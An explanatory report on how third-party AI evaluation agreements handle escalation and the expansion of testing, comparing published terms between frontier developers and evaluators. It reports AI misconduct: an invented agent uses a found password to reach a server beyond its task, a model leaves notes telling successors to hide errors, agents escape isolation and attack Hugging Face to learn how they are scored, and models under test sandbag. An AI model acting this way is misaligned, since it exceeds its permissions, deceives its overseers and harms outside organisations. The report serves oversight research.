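# Escalation and test-expansion rules in third-party AI evaluation agreements

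## What are escalation and test-expansion rules, and why agree on them before testing starts?

In a third-party evaluation, a person or body outside an AI developer tests the developer's systems or examines its safety practices. Sometimes the evaluator finds something worse than expected, and someone has to decide whether to expand the testing, by how much and with what access, and whom to tell about the finding. Escalation and test-expansion rules are written terms that settle these questions before testing starts. They may appear in a contract between the two parties, a law or a licence.

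### The parties and the ordinary course of an evaluation

The developers are mostly the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The evaluators include the research lab Apollo Research, government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three uses for evaluators in its report on third-party assessments: confirming the developer's own results, testing safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. An evaluator that attacks a model's safeguards with methods of its own choosing will probably find things that nobody planned for, which is less likely when it reruns a fixed set of tests.

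A third-party evaluation begins with the engagement terms, the written agreement on scope, access, confidentiality, publication and duration. Scope means the systems, risks and questions that the evaluator may examine, and access means the models, data, code, records and staff it can reach while examining them. For example, a company's monitoring of its AI agents may be in scope even though the evaluator can't see the monitoring logs. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator works inside the company, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. This is called employee-like access if it is comparable to what the company's own staff have for similar work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October 2026.

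UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses AI tools for physicians' continuing education, publishes steps that illustrate the ordinary sequence. The work starts with a consultation and a readiness review, which confirm that the tool fits one of the available test packages (*Eligibility and Scope*). Staff then fix the scoring criteria before they look at any output (*Assessment Framework*). Near the end, the applicant may check a draft for factual errors about the system and the test conditions, but its comments cannot change the criteria (*Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*).

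Evaluations of frontier models follow much the same steps, though the last is more disputed. The developer usually has a redaction right, which lets it have specified kinds of information removed before publication. The evaluator may publish a limitation statement, which explains what it could not examine and how that weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include both. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

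This sequence works well enough when the results are roughly what the parties expected. But it offers no guidance for an adverse finding halfway through, meaning a result that suggests a system is more dangerous, or a safeguard weaker, than the developer claimed or the terms assumed.

### Looking further and telling someone

Test expansion means enlarging an evaluation after the parties have agreed on it, by adding runs, time, staff, systems or access. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority, such as a safety officer, a board or a government body. People use "escalation" loosely for both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an evaluator's concern that goes up to a company's board and, in a further sense, for an alert that passes from an automatic monitor to a human reviewer.

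Expansion and escalation are worth distinguishing because either can happen without the other. An evaluator can run a test five hundred more times and tell only its usual contact at the company, or it can report a single alarming result to the board without testing further.

Still, the quality of a warning often depends on the extra work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI specialists first thought two flaws in an OpenAI product were useless to attackers and learned otherwise only after further analysis. If they had stopped there, they would have had little reason to alert anyone.

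AI testing started well behind computer security in its rules for reporting flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had begun his career as a penetration tester, someone who probes software for weaknesses with the owner's permission. He told a 2024 workshop that penetration testing has rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, while his own practice with AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). METR's early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude had no such rules either. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.

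### The parts of a complete rule

A rule needs eight parts to be complete, meaning that the parties can follow it even under pressure without negotiating anything new. The right-hand column below fills in each part for an invented two-week test of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself).

| Part | Question | Terms in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or result starts the rule? | The agent acts outside the permissions of its task |
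| Declaration | Who decides that the trigger is met? | The evaluator's lead, once a colleague has checked the record of the run |
| Expansion | What grows: runs, time, staff, systems, access? | 600 fresh runs on similar tasks, one more tester, the logs of any affected server |
| Deadline | By when must the developer act? | Two days to open the logs |
| Default | What happens if the parties disagree? | The runs go ahead with existing access; a named outside expert rules on the logs within three days |
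| Cap | What is the most it can cost? | Ten extra days and a fixed sum for computing |
| Stopping condition | When is there enough evidence? | All 600 runs are complete |
| Notice | Who hears, and when? | The developer's head of safety on the same day; the board's safety committee if the action recurs |

If the developer must agree that the trigger has occurred, the evaluator can only ask for more testing. If the terms set no default for disagreements, testing ends on the original date, so the developer can win any disagreement by waiting. The cap limits what the developer pays, while the stopping condition keeps the evaluator from quitting too early or continuing after the question is answered. Notice should not wait for the expansion to finish, because the head of safety may want to restrict the agent that same evening.

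### Day nine

By day nine of the hypothetical test, the evaluator has completed 130 of its 200 planned runs. In the latest run, the agent finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to a server outside its task.

The evaluator has seen this once in 130 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 24 (a 95% confidence interval, treating the runs as independent). The behavior could therefore be very rare or fairly common. Finishing the plan would not help much, because even if the remaining 70 runs pass without incident, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 36.

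Suppose the terms have no rule for this. The evaluator asks its contact at the developer for the server's logs and ten more days. The contact has no authority to grant either and forwards the request to the legal and security teams, who have reasonable questions about customer data in the logs. The launch is due on day 21. On day 13, the day before the evaluator's access ends, the developer replies that it suspects a fault in the test set-up and will look into it internally.

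The evaluator could have spent its last five days on the strange login, but only by dropping tests that it had promised to complete. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. So the report contains only a limitation statement and, if the confidentiality terms allow, a record of one unexplained login. Senior people at the developer may not have heard about the login, even though nobody there has acted in bad faith.

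Under the terms in the table, a colleague checks the record on day nine, the evaluator's lead declares the trigger met, and the head of safety hears that evening. The fresh runs start on day ten and go faster than the original ones because the tasks need little new preparation. On day twelve the agent repeats the behavior, so the board's safety committee hears too. The security team again objects to opening the logs, for the same reason as before. This time the objection goes to the named expert, who decides on day fourteen that the evaluator may read them on a company machine with customer data removed.

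The 600 runs end on day 22, two days before the cap, with nine unauthorised logins. That is a rate of 1.5%, with an interval from roughly 0.7% to 2.8%. According to the logs, all nine occurred where the agent could reach a working password, which gives the developer something it can fix. The developer had also known since signing that testing might run to day 24, and had set its launch date accordingly.

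If the incident had not recurred in 600 fresh runs, the evaluator could have reported with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 200. That would have been much better for a developer to publish than an unexplained incident.

### Why the bargaining has to come first

Before testing, neither side knows whether the trigger will fire. Suppose it fires in one evaluation out of ten, and that an expansion costs the developer $200,000 in staff time, computing and delay (both figures are invented). At signing, the rule has an expected cost of $20,000, and in return the developer gets an evaluation that outsiders have more reason to believe. If the trigger fires on day nine, the cost is the full $200,000, and the extra testing may well prove there is a problem that delays a launch. A developer could sensibly agree to the rule at signing but refuse the same expansion on day nine. By then it also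 knows roughly what it stands to lose, and it controls the evaluator's access.

Charnock and colleagues argue that clear access rights, agreed beforehand, reduce the risk that a developer will restrict access once a review is under way or keep evaluators from following up on concerning findings. Their argument is based on incentives, not on a comparison of evaluations with and without such terms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

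A developer's fear of looking guilty is not a reliable substitute for a written rule, because it discourages the developer from refusing further tests after a bad result only if outsiders would learn of the refusal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A refusal may also have an innocent explanation, such as the customer data in the invented logs, and outsiders have no good way to tell which refusals are innocent. Developers sometimes agree to more testing when they could have declined, but an evaluator can't count on that when planning. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI let a two-day visit by outside researchers grow to six days, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look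 independent at all* (2026).

A finding also changes the evaluator's incentives. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Any evaluator in that position has some reason not to push too hard if it wants to be invited back. A striking result can also tempt an evaluator to keep digging. Agreeing on a written trigger and stopping condition in advance restrains both tendencies, for much the same reason that the medical school fixes its scoring criteria before anyone looks at the outputs.

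### What the developer needs from the rule

Developers are concerned about the resources testing takes, as well as about bad news. The Frontier Model Forum notes that thoroughly replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff must also set up and supervise an outside team's access. Charnock and colleagues expect a predictable commitment to make both sides more willing to take part. Shortly before a launch, a developer would find it hard to sign an open-ended promise to test until the evaluator is satisfied, but it can put ten extra days into a schedule.

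Security is the other large concern. The Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. Reuters' sources describe a worry at Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators working on site could carry proprietary knowledge to rivals. Evaluators can also help protect this information. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. But improvising such protections during an expansion is risky, because access that a developer grants in a hurry may expose sensitive systems without adequate safeguards. If the terms already list the logs that evaluators may see in an expansion, the security team can prepare a redacted copy and a supervised machine in advance.

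OpenAI holds that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters. Such an agreement could include everything described above, but it could also fix the scope with no provision for expanding it. The developer could then refuse every later request by citing the contract.

### Surprises that nobody listed

The main difficulty is that the parties have to write the rule before they know what situations it must cover. Outside testing is valuable partly because it can produce results that nobody foresaw. OpenAI hopes that its assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Frontier Model Forum says that adversarial testing can reveal weaknesses that tests agreed in advance might miss. Charnock and colleagues concede that the parties may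 struggle to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need, and recommend a process for requesting more during the work.

A broadly worded trigger can cover behaviour its drafters did not foresee. "Acts outside the permissions of its task" covers a stolen password, a deleted file and an email to a stranger. But if the agent had instead recognised on day nine that it was being tested and deliberately done worse than it could, it would have broken no permission, and the trigger in the table would not have fired. Widening the trigger to "any concerning behaviour" would catch this case, but the parties would then have to argue about what counts as concerning in the middle of the test, with the launch approaching.

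A workable compromise is to pair specific triggers with a weaker general one. Under the general trigger, the evaluator's lead could declare any unlisted finding serious. The evaluator would then get, say, three extra days with its existing access, and the developer would have to answer requests for more access within two days and give reasons for any refusal. Three days may not settle the matter, but the evaluator could find out whether the behaviour recurs, and the developer would have to decide on further access while the test was still running.

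## What do published evaluation agreements say about widening the tests?

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026, and some of the terms are public. The clearest terms cover what the evaluators can see and publish. None of the terms discussed below requires a developer to expand a test after an adverse finding, although several let an evaluator ask for more access or change the direction of its work within fixed limits.

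The contracts may still contain a rule for widening the tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's announcement of 16 November, includes protocols on "scoping and iteration" and on "oversight and dispute resolution", and either could cover a procedure for enlarging a test. Anthropic described its arrangements in a blog post, which is a summary and may leave out much of the detail.

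An evaluator needs an expansion rule more when it starts with less access. If a company's staff may discuss anything outside a short list of exclusions, the evaluator can often follow up a strange result by asking them directly. If it may use only approved materials and speak only to approved people, most follow-up begins with a request. Anthropic's agreement with METR is close to the first arrangement, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is close to the second.

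### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

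Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The rule on sharing other information bears more directly on widening a test. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share it with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions.

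If METR's team found the stray login from the invented two-week test, they could ask the engineer responsible for the server about it that afternoon. The engineer could answer without special clearance, and might mention two similar logins from the month before. Much of this follow-up would need neither a trigger nor a formal expansion, because METR's access already covers it.

A written rule would still matter for the exclusions. If the server's logs contain customer data, someone at Anthropic has to remove it before METR can read them, and neither Reuters nor Infobae reports a deadline for this or says who decides whether a log counts as customer data. The exclusion of architecture could also hinder an investigation, for instance if METR wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Engineers are also permitted rather than required to share information, so one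 who is busy or nervous about a finding can decline.

Employee-like access makes each of the six people more effective, but it doesn't provide more staff or computing power if a result turns out to need several hundred new runs. The reported terms don't cover adding either one.

METR's publication rights partly make up for this. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the parties defined beforehand. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If Anthropic refused to open some logs, METR could presumably write about the refusal, which would be uncomfortable for Anthropic.

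Publishing an assessment is a slow way to raise an alarm. METR's staff work on site and could tell someone the same day, but the reported terms don't name a recipient who must respond.

According to Infobae, Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's desks and daily contact with staff, but it fits less well when the host refuses something, because METR has a contract rather than the legal powers of a bank regulator.

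### What would move SecureBio up a tier

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic said on its blog that it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, according to Reuters.

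This is the closest thing to an expansion clause in Anthropic's known terms, and it lacks most parts of a complete rule. It is triggered when the review ends, whatever the review finds. Anthropic makes the decision, with no reported standard or deadline, and a promise to "consider" something doesn't commit the company to any outcome. If SecureBio concluded that the chapter's claims about weapons were badly supported, it would still finish the job with first-tier access and would need Anthropic's approval to publish. It would then have to wait for Anthropic to decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

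Anthropic's own standards show how limited a first-tier review is. Infobae lists four conditions that the company sets for evaluators of frontier models:

- enough expertise to notice when an evaluation is failing, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned;
- financial and operational independence from the developer;
- access that extends to how the developer trained the models and how the safeguards work;
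- freedom to publish observations without prior restriction.

A reviewer that needs approval to publish doesn't meet the last condition. SecureBio's work is probably closer to an outside check on one chapter, and Anthropic describes its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also working with Anthropic on evaluations and adversarial testing, but little about the terms is public.

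### Apollo Research at OpenAI

Of OpenAI's four agreements, the one with Apollo Research is the best documented. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. There is some precedent for such behavior. OpenAI found earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions telling later versions of itself to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

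OpenAI has framed the work as a test of four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will assess these in two stages, publishing one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability.

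For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It will also provide relevant training data, evaluation results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. Apollo will have access to researchers who can provide context, and to tools and computing for its own tests.

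Apollo gets a lot of material, but UA.News reports that its access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. Suppose Apollo finds one checkpoint that leaves a note like the one GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. It would want to know how often this happens, whether a related model does the same, and whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it before. The first question requires more runs on a model Apollo already has, so Apollo can probably do them if it has enough computing power. The second may require a model that is not on the agreed list, and the third requires the right person to be among Apollo's approved contacts. Apollo can therefore largely decide for itself to repeat a test, but OpenAI decides whether Apollo can extend its work to new systems or people.

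OpenAI's access list covers only the first stage, so the start of the second is a convenient time to revise access and adjust the work based on what Apollo has learned. But the second stage is planned from the start, so it isn't a response to a bad result and doesn't add time.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would compromise its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could be unfavourable. This constrains OpenAI, but the word "merely" leaves a gap. Evidence that a training method encourages deception would be unfavourable and could also be a trade secret, so OpenAI could withhold it as intellectual property without breaking its promise. Apollo would find that hard to contest because it would have to judge the sensitivity of something it hasn't seen. The invented test had a named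 outside expert for this kind of disagreement. OpenAI's protocol on dispute resolution presumably covers it too.

Adding people may also require OpenAI's consent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. If a finding called for a specialist Apollo had not proposed at the start, approval could take days.

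The scope of an agreement can also narrow. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users. It's unclear whether the article means a cut made after the work began or the limits Apollo announced in November. If it was a later cut, evaluators need terms that protect their existing access as well as terms for obtaining more.

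### What employees tell an assessor

Investigations often widen through conversations with staff, because an employee can point out something that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's terms for Apollo cover these conversations in more detail than any other kind of follow-up.

Apollo may speak to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally.

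An attestation is a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms a fact in its own name. Apollo can publish information based on employee discussions only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

For example, an approved engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo would then ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the gap, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still publish the gap if it has access to the August monitoring records and finds the gap there. If Apollo can't access those records, its readers will learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something and that the conclusions about internal use are weaker as a result, but they won't learn about the monitor.

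There are decent reasons for a rule like this. Engineers misremember things, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public report. An engineer may also speak more freely if a stray comment can't end up in print. But the rule is hardest to satisfy where the evaluator has least access, because independent confirmation takes records and OpenAI decides which records Apollo can see. The rule also restricts only publication. The quoted terms don't prevent Apollo from using the engineer's remark to decide where to look next, which may be the remark's most valuable use when widening a test.

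At Anthropic, by contrast, staff are reportedly allowed to talk to METR by default. An employee can approach METR without an introduction from the company, unless the subject falls into one of the excluded categories.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR also works with OpenAI, under different terms from those it has with Anthropic. OpenAI plans to run two assessments with METR. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) METR can sample the relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and records from the misalignment monitors.

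Within that run, and within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", METR would set its own priorities and keep revising its searches, analyses and experiments. This is the most useful published term in the four OpenAI agreements for an evaluator that finds something unexpected. If METR had planned to spend a week on one kind of failure and found a worse one on the first day, it could switch without asking anyone. The term applies only to that run, so METR would need a new agreement to find out whether an earlier model behaved the same way. It also doesn't increase the total effort, so time spent on an unexpected finding would leave less for other work.

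OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal", a document from October. METR's two engagements overlap in time and subject, so the difference between them can hardly be due to METR's competence and more likely reflects what each developer was willing to grant. The public terms come mostly from the two companies. METR's list of updates, which is not exhaustive, includes no announcement of either engagement.

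Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, has the shortest published term. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training. Transluce's staff will check how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

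An adverse finding here would be a flaw in a test. For example, Transluce might discover that one of OpenAI's checks for deception misses an obvious form of it. The natural next step would be to build a better check and run it on the models that passed the old one, which is a larger job than a review. A two-week wait for permission would use up a third of a six-week pilot, but only about a ninth of Apollo's four months. A deadline for the developer's reply therefore helps evaluators with the shortest contracts most.

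Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is of a different kind. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems a fair description. If Goodfire finds a problem during a training run, the people who can fix it will hear quickly, because Goodfire works for them. Those researchers would determine whether the problem is also reported to anyone more senior, or to anyone who might prefer to stop the run.

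### Growth from one agreement to the next

In the public record, an evaluator's access tends to grow between engagements, as METR's has with Anthropic. For its review of a 2025 report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That spring, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The six desks followed in October.

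OpenAI's arrangements may develop in a similar way. It calls the November agreements a first phase, and ITPro reports that the company expects further embedded engagements in the longer term. In October, METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. By the time of the November announcement, OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors, the second of METR's two. The vulnerabilities may have prompted this assessment, but that is not clear.

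Expanding access from one contract to the next is sensible because the evaluator can show that it keeps secrets and the developer can learn which kinds of access cause trouble. But it does little to help an evaluator follow up a finding on day nine of a test, because the launch may happen before the next contract. The developer also decides each time whether there will be another contract.

### Confidentiality and publication terms before November

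OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. It also mentions protection against blind spots, but an assessor brought in to check a particular claim has a natural reason to stop after checking it.

In the review of the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a broader redaction right than it has under Apollo's terms. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at the outset to let METR and Redwood describe the high-level scope and terms of their engagement, but could redact any other non-public information. The parties agreed on wording to describe the redactions, and the evaluators said in a summary statement at the top whether they believed anything important was missing. METR made a similar statement in its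 exercise with the four developers, reporting that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One of the principles was time to fix findings before publication. The November announcement also has a protocol on publication and "responsible disclosure periods", a computer security term for the time a researcher gives a company to repair a flaw before making it public.

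Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, look like an improvement on a right to redact anything non-public. This may not be a trend, since one job was a short investigation of a security breach and the other is a planned pilot. A disclosure period allows time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it, often for good reason, but it doesn't help the evaluator investigate the flaw unless its access continues in the meantime.

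### Government testing agreements

Government evaluators have worked under separate agreements since 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that these provided for testing before and after a model's release. The first result, published in November 2024, came from an evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart. The evaluators tested the model's biological, cyber and software capabilities and also tried to get around its safeguards, which drew out "answers that should have been prevented".

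The provision for testing after release helps evaluators widen their tests. In the invented case, the evaluator lost its access a week before the launch, with the strange login still unexplained. It could have kept investigating the login if the agreement had continued past the launch, though too late to influence the decision to launch.

Escalation also works differently when the institute's own staff run the test, because part of the government learns of a finding as soon as they do. For a government body to learn of a finding by METR or Apollo, someone has to pass it on, and the confidentiality terms may forbid that. Even when the institute's staff know, people with the power to act may not. The institute is part of the Department of Commerce, and a voluntary agreement doesn't in itself allow it to hold back a release.

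OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company's current agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are also voluntary. The work with CAISI later widened to the security of OpenAI's products, where CAISI's specialists found the two flaws that had at first seemed useless to attackers. OpenAI describes the collaboration as developing over time, which suggests that the parties agreed to the wider work as they went along. The agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they contain a rule for such cases.

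### Retesting after a repair

In a smaller and simpler case, UMass Chan Medical School has published rules for its programme on AI tools in physicians' education. They cover remediation, in which a developer repairs its product, and reassessment, in which the school tests it again. The school sets its scoring criteria in advance, so the first test has a definite end before anyone considers a repair.

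Retesting is easier to write into an agreement than expansion because the parties already know what the problem is and only need to find out whether the repair worked. An expanded test has to establish how common or serious a problem is, but the two can need similar numbers of runs. In the invented test, the agent made nine unauthorised logins in 600 runs, a rate of 1.5%. If the developer then hid the passwords, 50 runs without an unauthorised login would be weak evidence that the repair worked, since that would happen almost half the time even if the repair had done nothing. With 200 runs, the chance of a clean result after an ineffective repair falls to about 5%.

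The school's model suits a product with a known use and a standard set of tests. It would suit Apollo or METR less well, since their assessments are partly meant to find failures that no standard test covers. A frontier developer could still easily adopt one part of it by agreeing that the evaluator who finds a flaw will also test the fix. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic terms described above includes that commitment.

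### The terms side by side

In the table, "none reported" means that the terms discussed above include no such rule, although the contract may contain one. "Not public" means that the agreement's text is unavailable.

| Agreement | Trigger | Request for more access | Who decides | Time limit | Publication | Escalation route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | None reported | Staff may share information outside three excluded categories | None reported for disputed cases | None reported | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | None reported |
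| Anthropic and SecureBio | None reported | Anthropic will consider wider rights after the current review | Anthropic | None reported | Needs Anthropic's approval | None reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | None reported | Apollo may suggest staff contacts and ask for others; OpenAI has a protocol on scoping and iteration | OpenAI selects contacts and may withhold information on three grounds | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI has a protocol on oversight and dispute resolution |
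| OpenAI and METR | None reported | METR sets its own priorities within one training run; same scoping protocol | METR within the run; the parties agree on its boundaries | None reported | OpenAI has a protocol on publication and disclosure periods | Same oversight protocol |
| OpenAI and Transluce | None reported | Same scoping protocol | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers | Six weeks | Insights for the company and the public; same publication protocol | Same oversight protocol |
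| OpenAI and Goodfire | None reported | Same scoping protocol | None reported | None reported | Goodfire publishes findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience; same oversight protocol |
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Testing before and after release; other limits not public | The institute published results in 2024; terms not public | The evaluator is itself a government body; onward route not public |

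## What happened when findings went beyond the planned evaluation?

Four cases from 2026 can be traced through public records from the original plan to the aftermath. In March, METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and their time at the company grew from a planned two days to six. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic each found that models under test had attacked real organisations, and both stopped their tests.

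As far as the public accounts show, nobody had a written rule for expanding any of this work, so people settled questions as they came up. The four cases are public only because the organisations involved chose to publish them. If a developer had turned down an evaluator's request, there would probably be no public record of it, so these cases may make developers look more accommodating than they usually are.

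### METR at Anthropic

METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The exercise revealed several previously unknown flaws, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The exercise was meant to produce adverse findings like these, so the people who ran the monitors presumably expected to hear about flaws. There is no public sign of a formal escalation process, and a flaw with an obvious fix hardly needs one. The case is little evidence of how harder findings would be handled, such as a flaw that Anthropic thought unimportant, or one that it could fix only by switching off its agents for a week. Someone more senior would have to decide what to do about those.

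There is no public sign that the Anthropic pilot expanded in response to what the employee found. Charnock and colleagues describe both the pilot and the later work at OpenAI as limited by small teams, short periods and a narrow range of internal activity. The rest of Anthropic's monitoring stayed outside the pilot. A flaw in a monitor also raises the question of whether an agent has already got past it unnoticed. Answering that means searching old records, which is a much larger job than finding the flaw.

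### Two days at OpenAI become six

In July, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets, mostly to learn how the exercises were scored. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports an investigation by two METR employees and one from Redwood.

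On 29 July, the parties agreed to two days at OpenAI's premises, seven questions, and a fixed period of interest from 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already published as a guide to such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The team began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and almost immediately asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and the full message board of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing. OpenAI sent comments the next day and invited the team back.

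| Visit | Transcripts | Main gap at the end | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Unclear how OpenAI had chosen the data, and little time with the full message board | Invites the team back to ask about the data and continue its analysis |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the agents' activity is missing | Confirms the gap and offers a fuller set |
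| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little under 10% of activity on the board is missing | Reviews and redacts the final report, published 26 August |

On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but said it would go ahead with the existing set if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the existing set, saying a complete one would take substantially longer to put together.

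During the second visit, the team took a random sample of messages to check how much relevant activity was missing from its transcripts. It picked out the 15 messages that concerned the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but could find only three in the transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI offered the larger set of transcripts on 12 August. By the end of the third visit, the team could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in its data.

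The measurement may well have changed OpenAI's mind, since "about 70% is missing" is harder to dismiss than "some data could be missing". But OpenAI's own investigation was still going on, and the fuller set may have become available during it. Either way, other evaluators could copy the method, since estimating how much data they have not seen would let them make a much more specific request.

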